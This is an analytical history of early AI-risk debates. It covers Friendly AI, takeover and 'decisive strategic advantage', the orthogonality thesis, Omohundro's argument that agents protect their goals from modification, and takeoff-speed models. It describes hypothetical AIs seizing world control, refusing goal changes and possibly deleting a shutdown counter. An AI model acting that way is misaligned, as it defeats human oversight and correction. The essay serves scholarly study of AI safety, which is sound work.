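Brian Atkins, who ran the Institute, objected to delay on other grounds. He wrote that 150,000 people were dying every day and asked Samantha Atkins to multiply that by ten years. The total is about 550 million people, or 9 per cent of the world's population in 2001. Even if a Friendly AI would have prevented all these deaths, a ten-year delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than nine percentage points. That is true even without counting people not yet born. A year earlier Yudkowsky had put the chance that a Sysop would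 work at between 10 and 70 per cent, which left plenty of room for an improvement of that size.

### One AI in charge

*Creating Friendly AI* presents the single-leader premise as the "default" scenario, in which one seed AI becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology as fast as physical processes allow. Yudkowsky thought commercial services already offered a way to begin. An AI that worked out how proteins fold could order custom DNA from one laboratory, have another turn it into proteins, and use those to build its first machines. He wrote that the AI would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power" as a direct consequence of how fast it could improve itself.

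But if the first useful machines took six two-week rounds of experiments, the leader would need three months, and a rival that started a month later could still catch up. The step from proteins to nanotechnology was also a guess. AI systems can now predict the shapes of most proteins, but that kind of nanotechnology has not followed.

Yudkowsky called an AI that used its power to bring humanity safely through the change a Transition Guide. Many readers would object that no truly Friendly AI would seek that much power, but he thought they were confusing having power with abusing it. He argued that people rightly distrust humans with power because evolution gave humans a tendency to misuse it, and that an AI has no such history. He saw no good reason for a Transition Guide not to race to superintelligence at full speed, provided that power can corrupt only humans. That condition doesn't cover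 an AI with a slightly wrong goal, which could take control to serve that goal even if it had no desire for power.

In the next stage, the Transition Guide might become the Sysop that Yudkowsky had described to den Otter. He compared the Sysop to an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make killing or altering someone without permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics. He imagined it offering everyone a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth. Its model of right and wrong would rest largely on volition. Death, for example, would be bad only because someone did not want to die.

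Yudkowsky also explained why he preferred one Sysop to many independent communities, like those in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. If every new superintelligence founded its own community, one of them would eventually be an aggressor. If each had a 1 per cent chance of being one, the chance of at least one aggressor would be 63 per cent among a hundred superintelligences and 95 per cent among three hundred. If attack is stronger than defence, the aggressor takes everything that existing superintelligences do not protect. If defence is stronger, nobody can rescue the victims of a ruler who creates minds to torture them.

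This is an argument that a single overseer would be better than many, not that one will arise. Having only one would also make its goals more important. However, Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to be a subgoal that a Friendly AI would adopt only if the facts supported it, rather than a goal that programmers built in. If no single entity can be trusted with so much power, a Friendly AI should discover this and arrange for several independent civilisations.

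### Goals that last because the AI wants them

The non-convergence premise has better support. In a long chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky applies the answer he had given Zero Powers about resentment to other motives, including selfishness, retaliation and political rebellion. He argues that greater intelligence would produce neither these motives nor kindness.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested in 2000 that an AI asked to prove the Goldbach conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them from interfering. Yudkowsky complained that Minsky had not thought very far about such cases. *Creating Friendly AI* discusses a similar one, in which an AI turns the Solar System into computers to solve a mathematical problem. Yudkowsky answers that the story is alarming only because everyone in the audience recognises the act as unfriendly.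 He argues that the knowledge the AI lacks therefore exists in human minds, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn it. He considers the difficulty unique to Friendly AI to be making the AI *want* to learn it.

Yudkowsky also described what an AI with that wish would converge on. He distinguished what all humans share, how they differ in degree, and the beliefs and memories that make up a personality. He wanted the AI to base its final morality on the first two and leave out its programmers' personal views. He pictured everyone's preferences laid on top of one another, with selfish ones largely cancelling because each favours a different person, and altruistic ones adding up like light waves in a laser. In 1999 he had hoped that any sufficiently intelligent mind would find the right goals, but by 2001 he expected this only of a mind that started with the right structure.

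He did not expect that structure to last because programmers had made it unalterable. A seed AI can rewrite any of its code, so a rule that it does not want to follow is only an obstacle. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote. As he had told den Otter, a mind changes its goals on purpose only if the change serves the goals it already has. (The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a general argument for goal preservation in 2008.)

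An AI that keeps its goal is dangerous if the goal is wrong. In February 2002, Yudkowsky told Zero Powers he feared that, without additional design work, an AI's goals would be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even where people would find them stupid.

His solution was to turn the supergoal into something about which the AI could be mistaken. In what he called external reference semantics, "Friendliness" refers to something outside the AI's current description of it, and what the programmers say is evidence about it. Take an AI that is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly, and a programmer who is right about such questions 95 per cent of the time (the numbers are not his). If the programmer says that the action is not Friendly, the AI's confidence falls to

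$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

The AI drops the action because dropping it is now the better way to be Friendly. If the action itself were its supergoal, the AI would learn only that someone was obstructing it.

The AI also has to consider what led the programmers to write what they did. If one of them types "Fierndly" and corrects it, the AI should conclude that the intention matters more than the keystrokes. Later it should examine the intention too, and discount a programmer's moral judgement if it was based on a factual mistake. Eventually it should be able to question the design of its own goal system. Yudkowsky called this causal validity semantics. He thought it "nearly certain" that programmers would make errors, so he asked for an architecture that could recover from them.

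The term "lock-in" came later, and it describes something Yudkowsky wanted to prevent. In 2003 he told a critic that one civilisation leaving a permanent mark on the next billion years would be no fairer than one person doing so. He thought a Friendly AI should inherit the human capacity for moral improvement, not "a morality frozen in time".

Under his design, the future still depends on how the first AI starts out, but its first method of revising its values now matters more than its first list of values. An AI that starts with no wish to accept correction has no reason to acquire one, and an AI with a bad method will revise its values in the wrong direction.

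Goertzel (2002) doubted that Friendliness would survive even in a well-meaning AI. In an essay on the morality of AI, he accepted that a hard takeoff was plausible, though he said nobody could estimate the growth rate and that believers' guesses ran from minutes to years. But he theorized that minds naturally place abstract ideas above concrete ones. He considered Friendliness to humans a concrete value, and an unnatural one for a mind unlike ours, so he expected self-modification to overturn any system that put it at the top. He conceded that no science existed for working out the odds, but he thought such a failure was extremely likely, while Yudkowsky intuitively thought it was unlikely.

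In the same month Goertzel compared the question of goal stability to the weather. People had offered plausible arguments about the stability of weather systems until they learned about chaos, and he thought the real study of goal stability would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that a mind trying to improve itself makes choices and does not drift at random. If an observer of the finished AI saw only a complex dynamical system, he wrote, its makers would have "screwed up the job completely". Yudkowsky's reply fairly describes what the makers should aim for, but it is not evidence that they can achieve it. Goertzel's proposal to wait for experiments was more cautious. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) still thought a guarantee unlikely, but argued that developers could improve the odds.

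### Safeguards before the takeoff

If an AI can take off within hours and nobody can overpower it afterwards, its makers have to finish their work on its goals beforehand. Nothing ensures that they will, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the moment when a takeoff becomes possible depends on hardware and programming skill, and not at all on how much the AI has learned about Friendliness. He thought an unFriendly transhuman AI would probably mean a total loss for humanity, even if its makers kept it in a basement and it could communicate only through a text terminal.

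Learning from people has a further limit, which he called the Bayesian Boundary. The AI reaches it when it understands its programmers so well that it can predict everything they might tell it. Their words then carry no new information, so in the calculation above they would no longer change its mind. A well-designed AI would already have taken their good reasons into account. But if its goal system had a flaw that it could not represent as a flaw, no further advice would help.

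Yudkowsky thought the first real, though tiny, risk of a hard takeoff came on the day Lenat switched on EURISKO, when nobody yet knew that such programs would level off. He compared it to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had reportedly put the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere at three in a million and had written a paper to rule it out. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk from EURISKO at all. If it had taken off, nothing in its design would have made it friendly.

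He proposed a makeshift safeguard, "controlled ascent", for any self-improving program, however primitive. The AI temporarily holds back from a hard takeoff while its makers catch up with their work on its goals. The simplest version is a counter. If a program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop improving itself and call the programmers once it has made 50,000 that nobody has checked. At 51,000 it should save its state and shut down, and a separate piece of code should force a shutdown at 51,050.

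Yudkowsky wanted the program to check the counter after every improvement, because a lot can happen in an hour. If the usual thousand improvements a day began to double every hour, the AI would reach the first limit after about ten hours, the second less than two minutes later and the third after another five seconds. Nobody could react in the time between them, so the limits can only work as automatic brakes.

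Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff in which improvements got better but not more frequent. It would also miss an AI that needed fewer than 50,000 improvements to become generally intelligent, and a program might delete the counter because it looked like a bug. A more advanced AI would therefore have to agree with the safeguard. It would need to believe that too much unsupervised self-improvement might make it unFriendly, and so lower the value it placed on further improvement from, say, +1,000 to −100 when it reached the first limit. He admitted he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout. He also wanted the pause to be short compared with the project's lead, so that a less careful rival could not overtake it.

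He advised any company that seriously thought its AI might one day surpass humans to add each structural feature one step before the AI needed it, along with the tenth of the Friendliness content that produced 90 per cent of the benefit. The Institute set itself a higher standard, aiming to give its AI as much Friendliness as a mind of that intelligence could use. It also published *Guidelines on Friendly AI*, a set of numbered design recommendations. One was that an AI should model the process that had led to its creation. The Institute hoped to employ a "Friendship Evangelist" who could sign secrecy agreements and help competing projects.

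### Regulation and Hibbard's reply

Yudkowsky wanted to spread these ideas by persuasion and opposed making them law. He also opposed relinquishment, the proposal by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, that humanity should give up dangerous technologies such as AI. Yudkowsky thought people would favour a plan with a small chance of avoiding all danger even if it was much riskier overall. In his example, they might prefer a plan with a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk of extinction (85.5 per cent overall) to one that was certain to carry a 20 per cent risk.

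Yudkowsky did not believe humanity was united enough to relinquish AI. As computers improved, AI would come within reach of rogue nations, then small factions and finally a lone hacker. He wanted to see people abolish nuclear weapons, as a test, before they claimed they could halt the progress of computing. He also argued that delay would make matters worse, because more computing power makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make Friendliness easier to design. With enough power, crude methods such as artificial evolution would work, and careful projects would lose their advantage. He thought humanity might then survive ten competing leading projects, but not a hundred.

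Yudkowsky opposed regulation for three reasons. He expected officials to choose the rules that sounded safest, such as unbreakable Asimov Laws, which a self-rewriting AI would treat as obstacles. He thought rules about real design features would be hard to enforce, just as a law requiring well-structured software would produce software that only looked well structured. And he trusted the existing situation because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness.

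His own account of computing power undermines that last reason. He expected that more powerful computers would eventually reduce the talent needed to build AI to well below the talent needed to make it Friendly. From then on, a team's lead in the race would no longer suggest that it could make its AI safe.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, attacked this trust in researchers. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on researchers' desktop machines. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would want political and military power. He argued that only a public movement and a regulator that inspected AI projects could make them protect everyone's interests. Hibbard noted that the guidelines left words such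 as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so an owner could define them to suit itself. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness required an AI to understand most of humanity, which left the programmers to choose its values until it became superintelligent.

Yudkowsky granted that the theory was incomplete and that a young AI would need teaching that he had not yet specified. But he thought Hibbard feared the wrong people. He argued that nobody who understood morality well enough to build it into a mind would use that skill for profit, and that anyone who tried without the understanding would get an AI that did not do what they thought they had told it to. People who fought over an AI's values, he wrote, were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He listed and rejected six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics, including that no hard takeoff would occur,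 that there would be no "first" AI and that officials could tell a safe design from an unsafe one. He added that he might regard the matter as ordinary politics if AIs could not take off.

On 26 May 2003 Hibbard set out his full case for regulation. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the Singularity to come years or decades after them, because a mind needs experience to mature. He thought regulation would do more harm than good until there was a breakthrough. After that, designers should have to prove to a regulator that their AIs were safe, as makers of other dangerous products do. He argued that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while the government could spend as heavily as it had on the Manhattan Project. He put the chance that unregulated AI would be unsafe at close to 1. He admitted that other countries might not regulate AI,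 and that regulation would come too late if the change was too fast for the public to react.

Goertzel, whose comments Hibbard was answering, thought the most important disagreement was over the speed of the takeoff. He forecast a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find reassuring. Yudkowsky could not rely on the safe engineering assumption to argue against regulation, because a cautious planner should want regulation if it helps in a slow takeoff and is merely useless in a fast one. He had to show that regulation would do harm in a fast takeoff, by forcing a bad theory on competent projects or by letting careless ones take the lead.

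Hibbard's point about ownership also still applies in a hard takeoff, because somebody owns the computer and employs the people who write the first AI's goals. Yudkowsky replied that a selfish owner would accidentally destroy the world rather than rule it. If he is right, the most dangerous builder is an incompetent one with a very large computer. A government could try to keep very large computers away from incompetent builders without having to understand anyone's theory of Friendliness.

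## 2002 to 2014: the claim enters philosophy and meets its main critics

Until 2002 people argued about the first AI's goals mostly on mailing lists and the Singularity Institute's website. Bostrom put the case to academic philosophers in 2003 in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that the choice of a superintelligence's top-level goal was "of the utmost importance", and that "our entire future may hinge" on how people handled it.

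The paper is only a few pages long, but it contains all four premises. Bostrom thought getting from the AI of 2003 to human level would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days rather than years. He thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival, because it could kill other agents, persuade them or block their attempts to interfere. It would not necessarily care about people. In an example that later became famous, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. A superintelligence would also keep its goal, just as a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

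The argument for speed is the weakest of these because it compares two difficulties without measuring either. If human-level AI takes fifty years and the step beyond it is a tenth as hard, that step would still take five years, which is long enough for people to respond.

Bostrom limited the argument about friends to minds with a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and may have no top goal. He saw this as a good reason to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal, although it would preserve a mistaken goal just as reliably. To make mistakes less likely, he suggested asking the AI to work out what people meant by a request, or how they would judge an outcome after thinking about it for a very long time.

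In 1998 he had told Yudkowsky that a year's delay could be worth it, but now he thought people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from nanotechnology. Suppose that nanotechnology has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone and superintelligence a 30 per cent chance (the figures are not his). If nanotechnology comes first, people face both dangers, for a total risk of 44 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, the risk is 30 per cent. Hurrying therefore lowers the total risk only if the risk from the AI itself stays below 44 per cent.

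### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) extended the argument about friends to almost any goal. He argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One such drive is to protect their goals from modification.

In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) illustrated this with an agent that loves books. A malicious arsonist might try to persuade it to adopt the goal of burning them. Suppose the agent counts each surviving book as one point and has a thousand books in its care. By its present goal, it expects to score 1,000 if it keeps that goal and zero if it adopts the new one, because it would then burn the books. It would be pleased with the fire afterwards, but it has to decide before its goal changes,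 so it refuses.

The agent in this argument chooses the action it expects to serve its goal best, and it can foresee the results of changing itself. Omohundro thought most AIs would become agents of this kind because inconsistency leads to avoidable losses. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending money and never ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. A self-improving AI could look for inconsistencies in its own design and remove them before anyone exploited them.

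This explains why an AI might become consistent, but not which goals it will have when it does. The traveller can escape the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences, and each choice leads to a different favourite city. An AI that starts with conflicting aims therefore has to change some of them before it has a definite goal to protect, and what its makers wrote at the start may not decide which aims survive.

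In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues later put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and worked out when it holds. They found that the ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges the future by its current utility function. An agent that judged each future by the goal it would have at the time would give 1,000 points to either saving the books or burning them, so it would have no reason to refuse the arsonist. It would also swap either goal for an easier one.

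Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. An agent might give itself a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks. He credited this example to Carl Shulman, a researcher who also took part in the debate with Hanson later that year. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others would trade with it. It might also change a goal because others wanted it to, because it had preferences about its own goals, or because part of its utility function took up too much storage to be worth keeping.

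Deterrence and trade require other agents strong enough to harm or benefit the AI. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) takes this furthest, arguing that an AI whose survival depends on how its peers treat it may abandon almost all of its original goals. An AI without rivals has no such reason to change. The persistence premise is therefore more likely to hold if the single-leader premise is true, and someone who expects many AIs of similar strength has reason to doubt both.

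### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom's 2012 paper also gave the non-convergence premise its usual philosophical form, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

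Bostrom anticipated the reply that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would answer this, but Bostrom did not want to rely on it. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. He also granted that a fully rational agent might have to respond to moral facts, but an AI could lack whatever faculty that requires and still be very good at achieving its goals. By this argument, superintelligence alone would not be enough to fulfill Yudkowsky's 1998 hope that superintelligences would do whatever was right.

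The thesis has modest exceptions. A very simple mind cannot hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to become less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which goals are possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals real AIs will have. Bostrom noted that it also does not imply that giving an AI a particular goal is easy, even for people who know how to build the rest of the mind.

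### One project against the whole economy

In late 2008, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument from ten years earlier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They use "foom" to mean a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. They spent much of the debate on whether a single project could advance so fast that it overtook everyone else combined.

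Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, tools improving one another had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy at most three times in history.

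Hanson then offered a real test, the case of the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had seen the potential of the century's most powerful invention long before most people, and he led a skilled group for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

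Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team had improved its tools but not its brains. He had developed his 1998 contrast between evolution and a seed AI into a general account of history, in which the level that does the designing is usually "protected", meaning that the things it designs do not change it. Sex was an exception because it made evolution more effective, and science was a partial exception. In an AI that rewrote its own design, the level doing the thinking would not be protected. Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested, whereas he was using ideas about innovation that social scientists had checked against many cases.

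Even if Yudkowsky was right, his account explains only why such an AI might improve faster than people do, not why it would outpace other AIs, which could also rewrite themselves.

**Leaks and trade.** Hanson listed what makes the best competitor in a race much better than the next. The margin grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if competitors can learn about each other's work or use common standards. It also shrinks if they can buy inputs from one another, because a winner's gains then benefit its suppliers too. He thought early life had been an extreme case, in which one form eliminated all others without trace, and that farming and industry had produced much less one-sided results, mainly because information leaked more. Yudkowsky accepted these factors but added another, the speed at which a competitor's output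 becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not.

Yudkowsky also doubted that whoever was ahead would share their method. In his example, a state has advanced nanotechnology, learns to run copies of human researchers on computers and is one day ahead of its rivals. Within a couple of hours, the copies might be thinking a million times faster than people, fast enough to do more than 2,700 years of thinking in a day. To share its method, the state would have to trust every partner not to hide a trick that made that partner's copies ten times faster still. Shulman added that a US or Chinese president who understood the situation would nationalise any company about to succeed.

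Hanson had a more basic reason to doubt that one project could succeed on its own. In his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", he described people's habit of imagining future technology as self-sufficient. Futurists imagine space colonies that import nothing and factories that can make everything, yet there is little interest in building such a colony in Antarctica, where it would be easier. He thought a "local singularity" was another such dream, because it assumes that a small group can make great progress in one field without advances made elsewhere. Such a group may grow more capable in isolation, but less than it would by trading with others.

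Yudkowsky replied that computers already did most of their own work. A typical computer did not send hard calculations to distant specialised processors, even though sending data cost very little. Hanson answered that this arrangement suited the conditions of the time, and that nobody knew which way those conditions would change. Yudkowsky's example is weaker now, since the largest AI systems run in distant data centres on specialised chips. It also shows how little either man could infer about a future economy from the current one.

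A later post on Hanson's blog, *How Different AGI Software*, compares a general AI's abilities to those of a whole nation, because the AI would have to do almost every mental task that matters to an economy. A firm's abilities are much narrower. By this reasoning, a small team might make a sudden breakthrough in a program that plays Go, but that would be little evidence that the team could make one across all those tasks at once.

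On 29 November Hanson raised a different objection to talk of a single winner. He argued that if enough people believe a technology will let one side take everything, they will refuse to share it and devote all their resources to getting it first, which makes the belief come true. He called the result a "total tech war" and urged people to "give peace a chance".

Yudkowsky answered by describing three kinds of technological landscape. On a smooth one, nobody gets far ahead even if nobody shares discoveries. On a steep one, a leader can dominate the rest only by keeping its discoveries instead of trading them. On one with cliffs, a participant can take over the world by making one further discovery, even if everyone had shared everything until then. Fear of a single winner creates one only on the steep landscape, because that is the only one where sharing changes the outcome. He thought nanotechnology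 was probably steep and AI had cliffs. Hanson replied that anyone who claimed AI was far more one-sided than every earlier technology needed "a damn good additional argument", and that he had not seen one.

Yudkowsky expected an unFriendly AI to take over if it had the opportunity. In his example, the AI gains 10 points from sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 from taking over the universe. Even if a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, attacking has the higher expected score once the chance of success exceeds 1 per cent. With these payoffs, the gains from trade deter the AI from attacking only while almost everyone else combined is much stronger than the AI. Many owners and companies trade peacefully because they have far less to gain from conquest than the AI does, and because laws and police make conquest riskier.

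Hanson pointed out that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world could be dangerous even if AIs could not easily do so, because the announcement could provoke other people into a serious conflict.

At the end of November Hanson said he could believe that a mind's design affects how fast it improves. He found it hardest to accept that a small team would soon design a mind that could double its abilities in, say, an hour, far faster than a rival team could react. He said the "key issues" came from this difference in timescale.

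If a rival copies everything the leader does one month later, the leader is ahead by a factor of two raised to the number of doublings in a month. With a doubling time of one month, the leader is twice as capable as the rival. With a doubling time of one week, it is about twenty times as capable, and with a doubling time of one day, about a billion times. Leaks that would keep a race close in an ordinary industry would be useless if capability doubled every day. Much of the dispute about a single leader was therefore about speed, which Yudkowsky still had no measurement of.

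Hanson relied on cases in which people with unchanged brains used better tools. These cases were the only evidence anyone had in 2008. They are good evidence about companies, but weaker evidence about an AI that does the research itself.

### Legg's doubt about the order of work

If one project can outrun the rest, it matters a great deal whether that project has solved the problem of goals. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, raised this issue in a comment on Yudkowsky's post of 30 September 2008 about his change of mind in 2002. As Legg understood it, the Institute planned to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness before building a powerful AI. He called this risky because people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer to find than the first powerful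 AI would take to build, so a team that waited for it was unlikely to finish first.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate module. He saw making an AI that does the right thing as a version of the problem of making an AI, with a large share of possible designs ruled out as unstable. He thought people had to ignore their rivals and the time pressure to see what the problem required. Legg answered that his point still stood, because Yudkowsky had one small group among many, and it was attempting a harder problem than the others with fewer of the available methods.

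Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there was no point in building AI sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. That is a sound reason not to launch an unsafe AI, but it doesn't help a careful team influence the future if somebody else launches one first. If Legg was right and the four premises hold, the first AI's goals will come from people who have not solved the problem.

In a later reply, a reader suggested that a careful team could give its results to whichever developer was about to finish the AI. This would require a theory of Friendliness that fits many designs. If Friendliness is as inseparable from the rest of the AI as Yudkowsky said, that developer might have to start again to use the theory.

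### Returns on reinvested thought

By 2013 Yudkowsky accepted that the question of speed needed a more formal treatment. The philosopher David Chalmers had helped by identifying the key assumption in Good's argument, that within a certain class of systems, an increase in intelligence produces a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the quantity at issue the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI uses its thinking to obtain better algorithms or more or faster computers, which let it do more thinking. The return is how much more thinking it can do each time.

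He introduced the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, as in the sums about self-improvement. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, increasing about sixteen thousand times, until Fermi shut it down.

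The growth was slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been 0.9946, too low to sustain a reaction. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

For an AI, an improvement that requires a new chip factory is like a delayed neutron, while rewriting its software, or buying or stealing time on existing computers, is like a prompt one. An AI could therefore have excellent returns in the long run and still improve slowly, if most of those returns depended on building things. This distinction separates the size of each gain from the time it takes, which is part of what Yudkowsky's 1998 arguments lacked.

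Yudkowsky described three positions in the debate.

| Position | Return on reinvestment | Main evidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence fizzle | *k* below 1 | Many computing problems need exponentially more effort for each steady gain | AIs are not worth their cost, and life goes on much as before |
| Intelligence combustion | *k* slightly above 1 | The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades | Growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy |
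| Intelligence explosion | *k* well above 1 from prompt gains alone | Human evolution did not need ever longer intervals for each gain | One AI pulls far ahead before it needs a new factory |

In the fizzle scenario, ability rises only as the logarithm of effort. Suppose an AI puts in a million units of effort and gets log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units of ability. If it adds those 6 units to its effort and tries again, its ability reaches only about 6.000003, so the feedback makes no practical difference.

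Yudkowsky said the middle position was roughly Hanson's, who had predicted that a world economy with human-level machines would double in anywhere from a month to a year. On this view, people would have some time to react, and no single AI would matter much compared with seven billion humans.

His main evidence for the explosion was the fossil record. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not seem to need exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. He admitted that this was a great simplification. The evidence counts against the fizzle if designers face roughly the same difficulties as evolution did, but small changes to a working brain might be easy for natural selection and hard for an engineer who doesn't understand it. The evidence also doesn't show how fast the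 explosion would be. If every gain takes the same effort and the available effort grows with intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially, but it could double every hour or every decade.

He proposed that each side write down its curves and say which of them were already inconsistent with history. He left this as an open problem and did not try to fill in the numbers. He doubted that anyone could work out when an explosion would occur.

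### Bostrom's equation and the decisive lead

Bostrom brought these arguments together in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote the speed of improvement as

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R},$$

where *I* is the system's intelligence and *O* is optimization power, the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving it. *R* is recalcitrance, which measures how hard the system is to improve. Optimization power includes the work of people outside the system and the work that the system does on itself. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system contributes more than everyone else does.

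Suppose that a team of programmers supplies one unit of effort, that the AI supplies as many units as it has intelligence, and that its intelligence starts at zero. If recalcitrance stays at 1 and time runs in years, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=1+I,\qquad I=e^t-1.$$

The programmers alone would raise the AI's intelligence by one unit a year. With the AI's help, they reach the crossover after about eight months. After five years its intelligence is 147 rather than 5, so growth is much faster but still takes years.

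The result depends on how recalcitrance changes. If it rises in proportion to the total effort, so that *R* = 1 + *I*, the AI's help only cancels the extra difficulty, and intelligence keeps growing by one unit a year. If it falls in inverse proportion to effort, so that *R* = 1/(1 + *I*), intelligence becomes infinite after exactly one year. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. An AI that had just learned to read well could absorb much of what people had written, and its owners could quickly buy it more hardware. These reasons support a rapid burst of progress at that stage, but the gain from reading existing text can't be repeated. The equation does not favour any of the three cases, and nobody could measure *R* for a machine that did not yet exist.

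Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for a project to achieve complete domination of the world. A project could use this advantage to form a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-maker at the highest level. A world government would also be a singleton. Whether a project gains this advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the next project.

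The worked example shows why if we add a rival that starts six months later. With constant recalcitrance, the leader's total effort is always about 65 per cent greater than the rival's, a comfortable lead but far from enough to control the world. With falling recalcitrance, the rival's AI has only just begun to match its own programmers when the leader's intelligence passes every limit. Even then, the leader must turn its intelligence into physical power before others can stop it, which the equation does not cover.

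### Goertzel's review

Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book in a paper with the same main title, *Superintelligence*, and noted that almost all of the book's central ideas had appeared earlier or at the same time in Yudkowsky's writing. He praised Bostrom's careful presentation of these ideas and accepted more of them than most AI researchers did. He agreed that machines could vastly exceed human intelligence and expected them to do so within years, rather than decades, of reaching human level, but he disagreed with what Bostrom and Yudkowsky said about goals.

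Goertzel wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds were likely to have in practice, and had little interest in what was possible "in principle". Classical thermodynamics, he wrote, allows someone's head to turn spontaneously into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about it. He argued that people would build, teach and use an AI, and that it would grow up in contact with them, rather than being picked at random from the space of all possible minds. He thought this process was very unlikely to lead to a superintelligence devoted to something as stupid as paperclips.

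This is a fair objection to anyone who derives a high probability of disaster from the orthogonality thesis alone. It is less effective against the worry that people will make a mistake in what they build and teach. That worry requires the thesis to show only that intelligence will not automatically correct the mistake, and in his doubts about stupid goals, Goertzel does not identify anything that would correct it.

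Goertzel also attacked the persistence premise. In a struggle between powerful AIs, he argued, a system that could create any successor it liked would have an advantage over one that accepted only successors with the same goals. The winners would therefore tend to be AIs that did not care about preserving their utility functions. But protecting its goals puts an AI at this disadvantage only if there is a struggle, and Goertzel himself thought a simple competition between powerful AIs not very likely.

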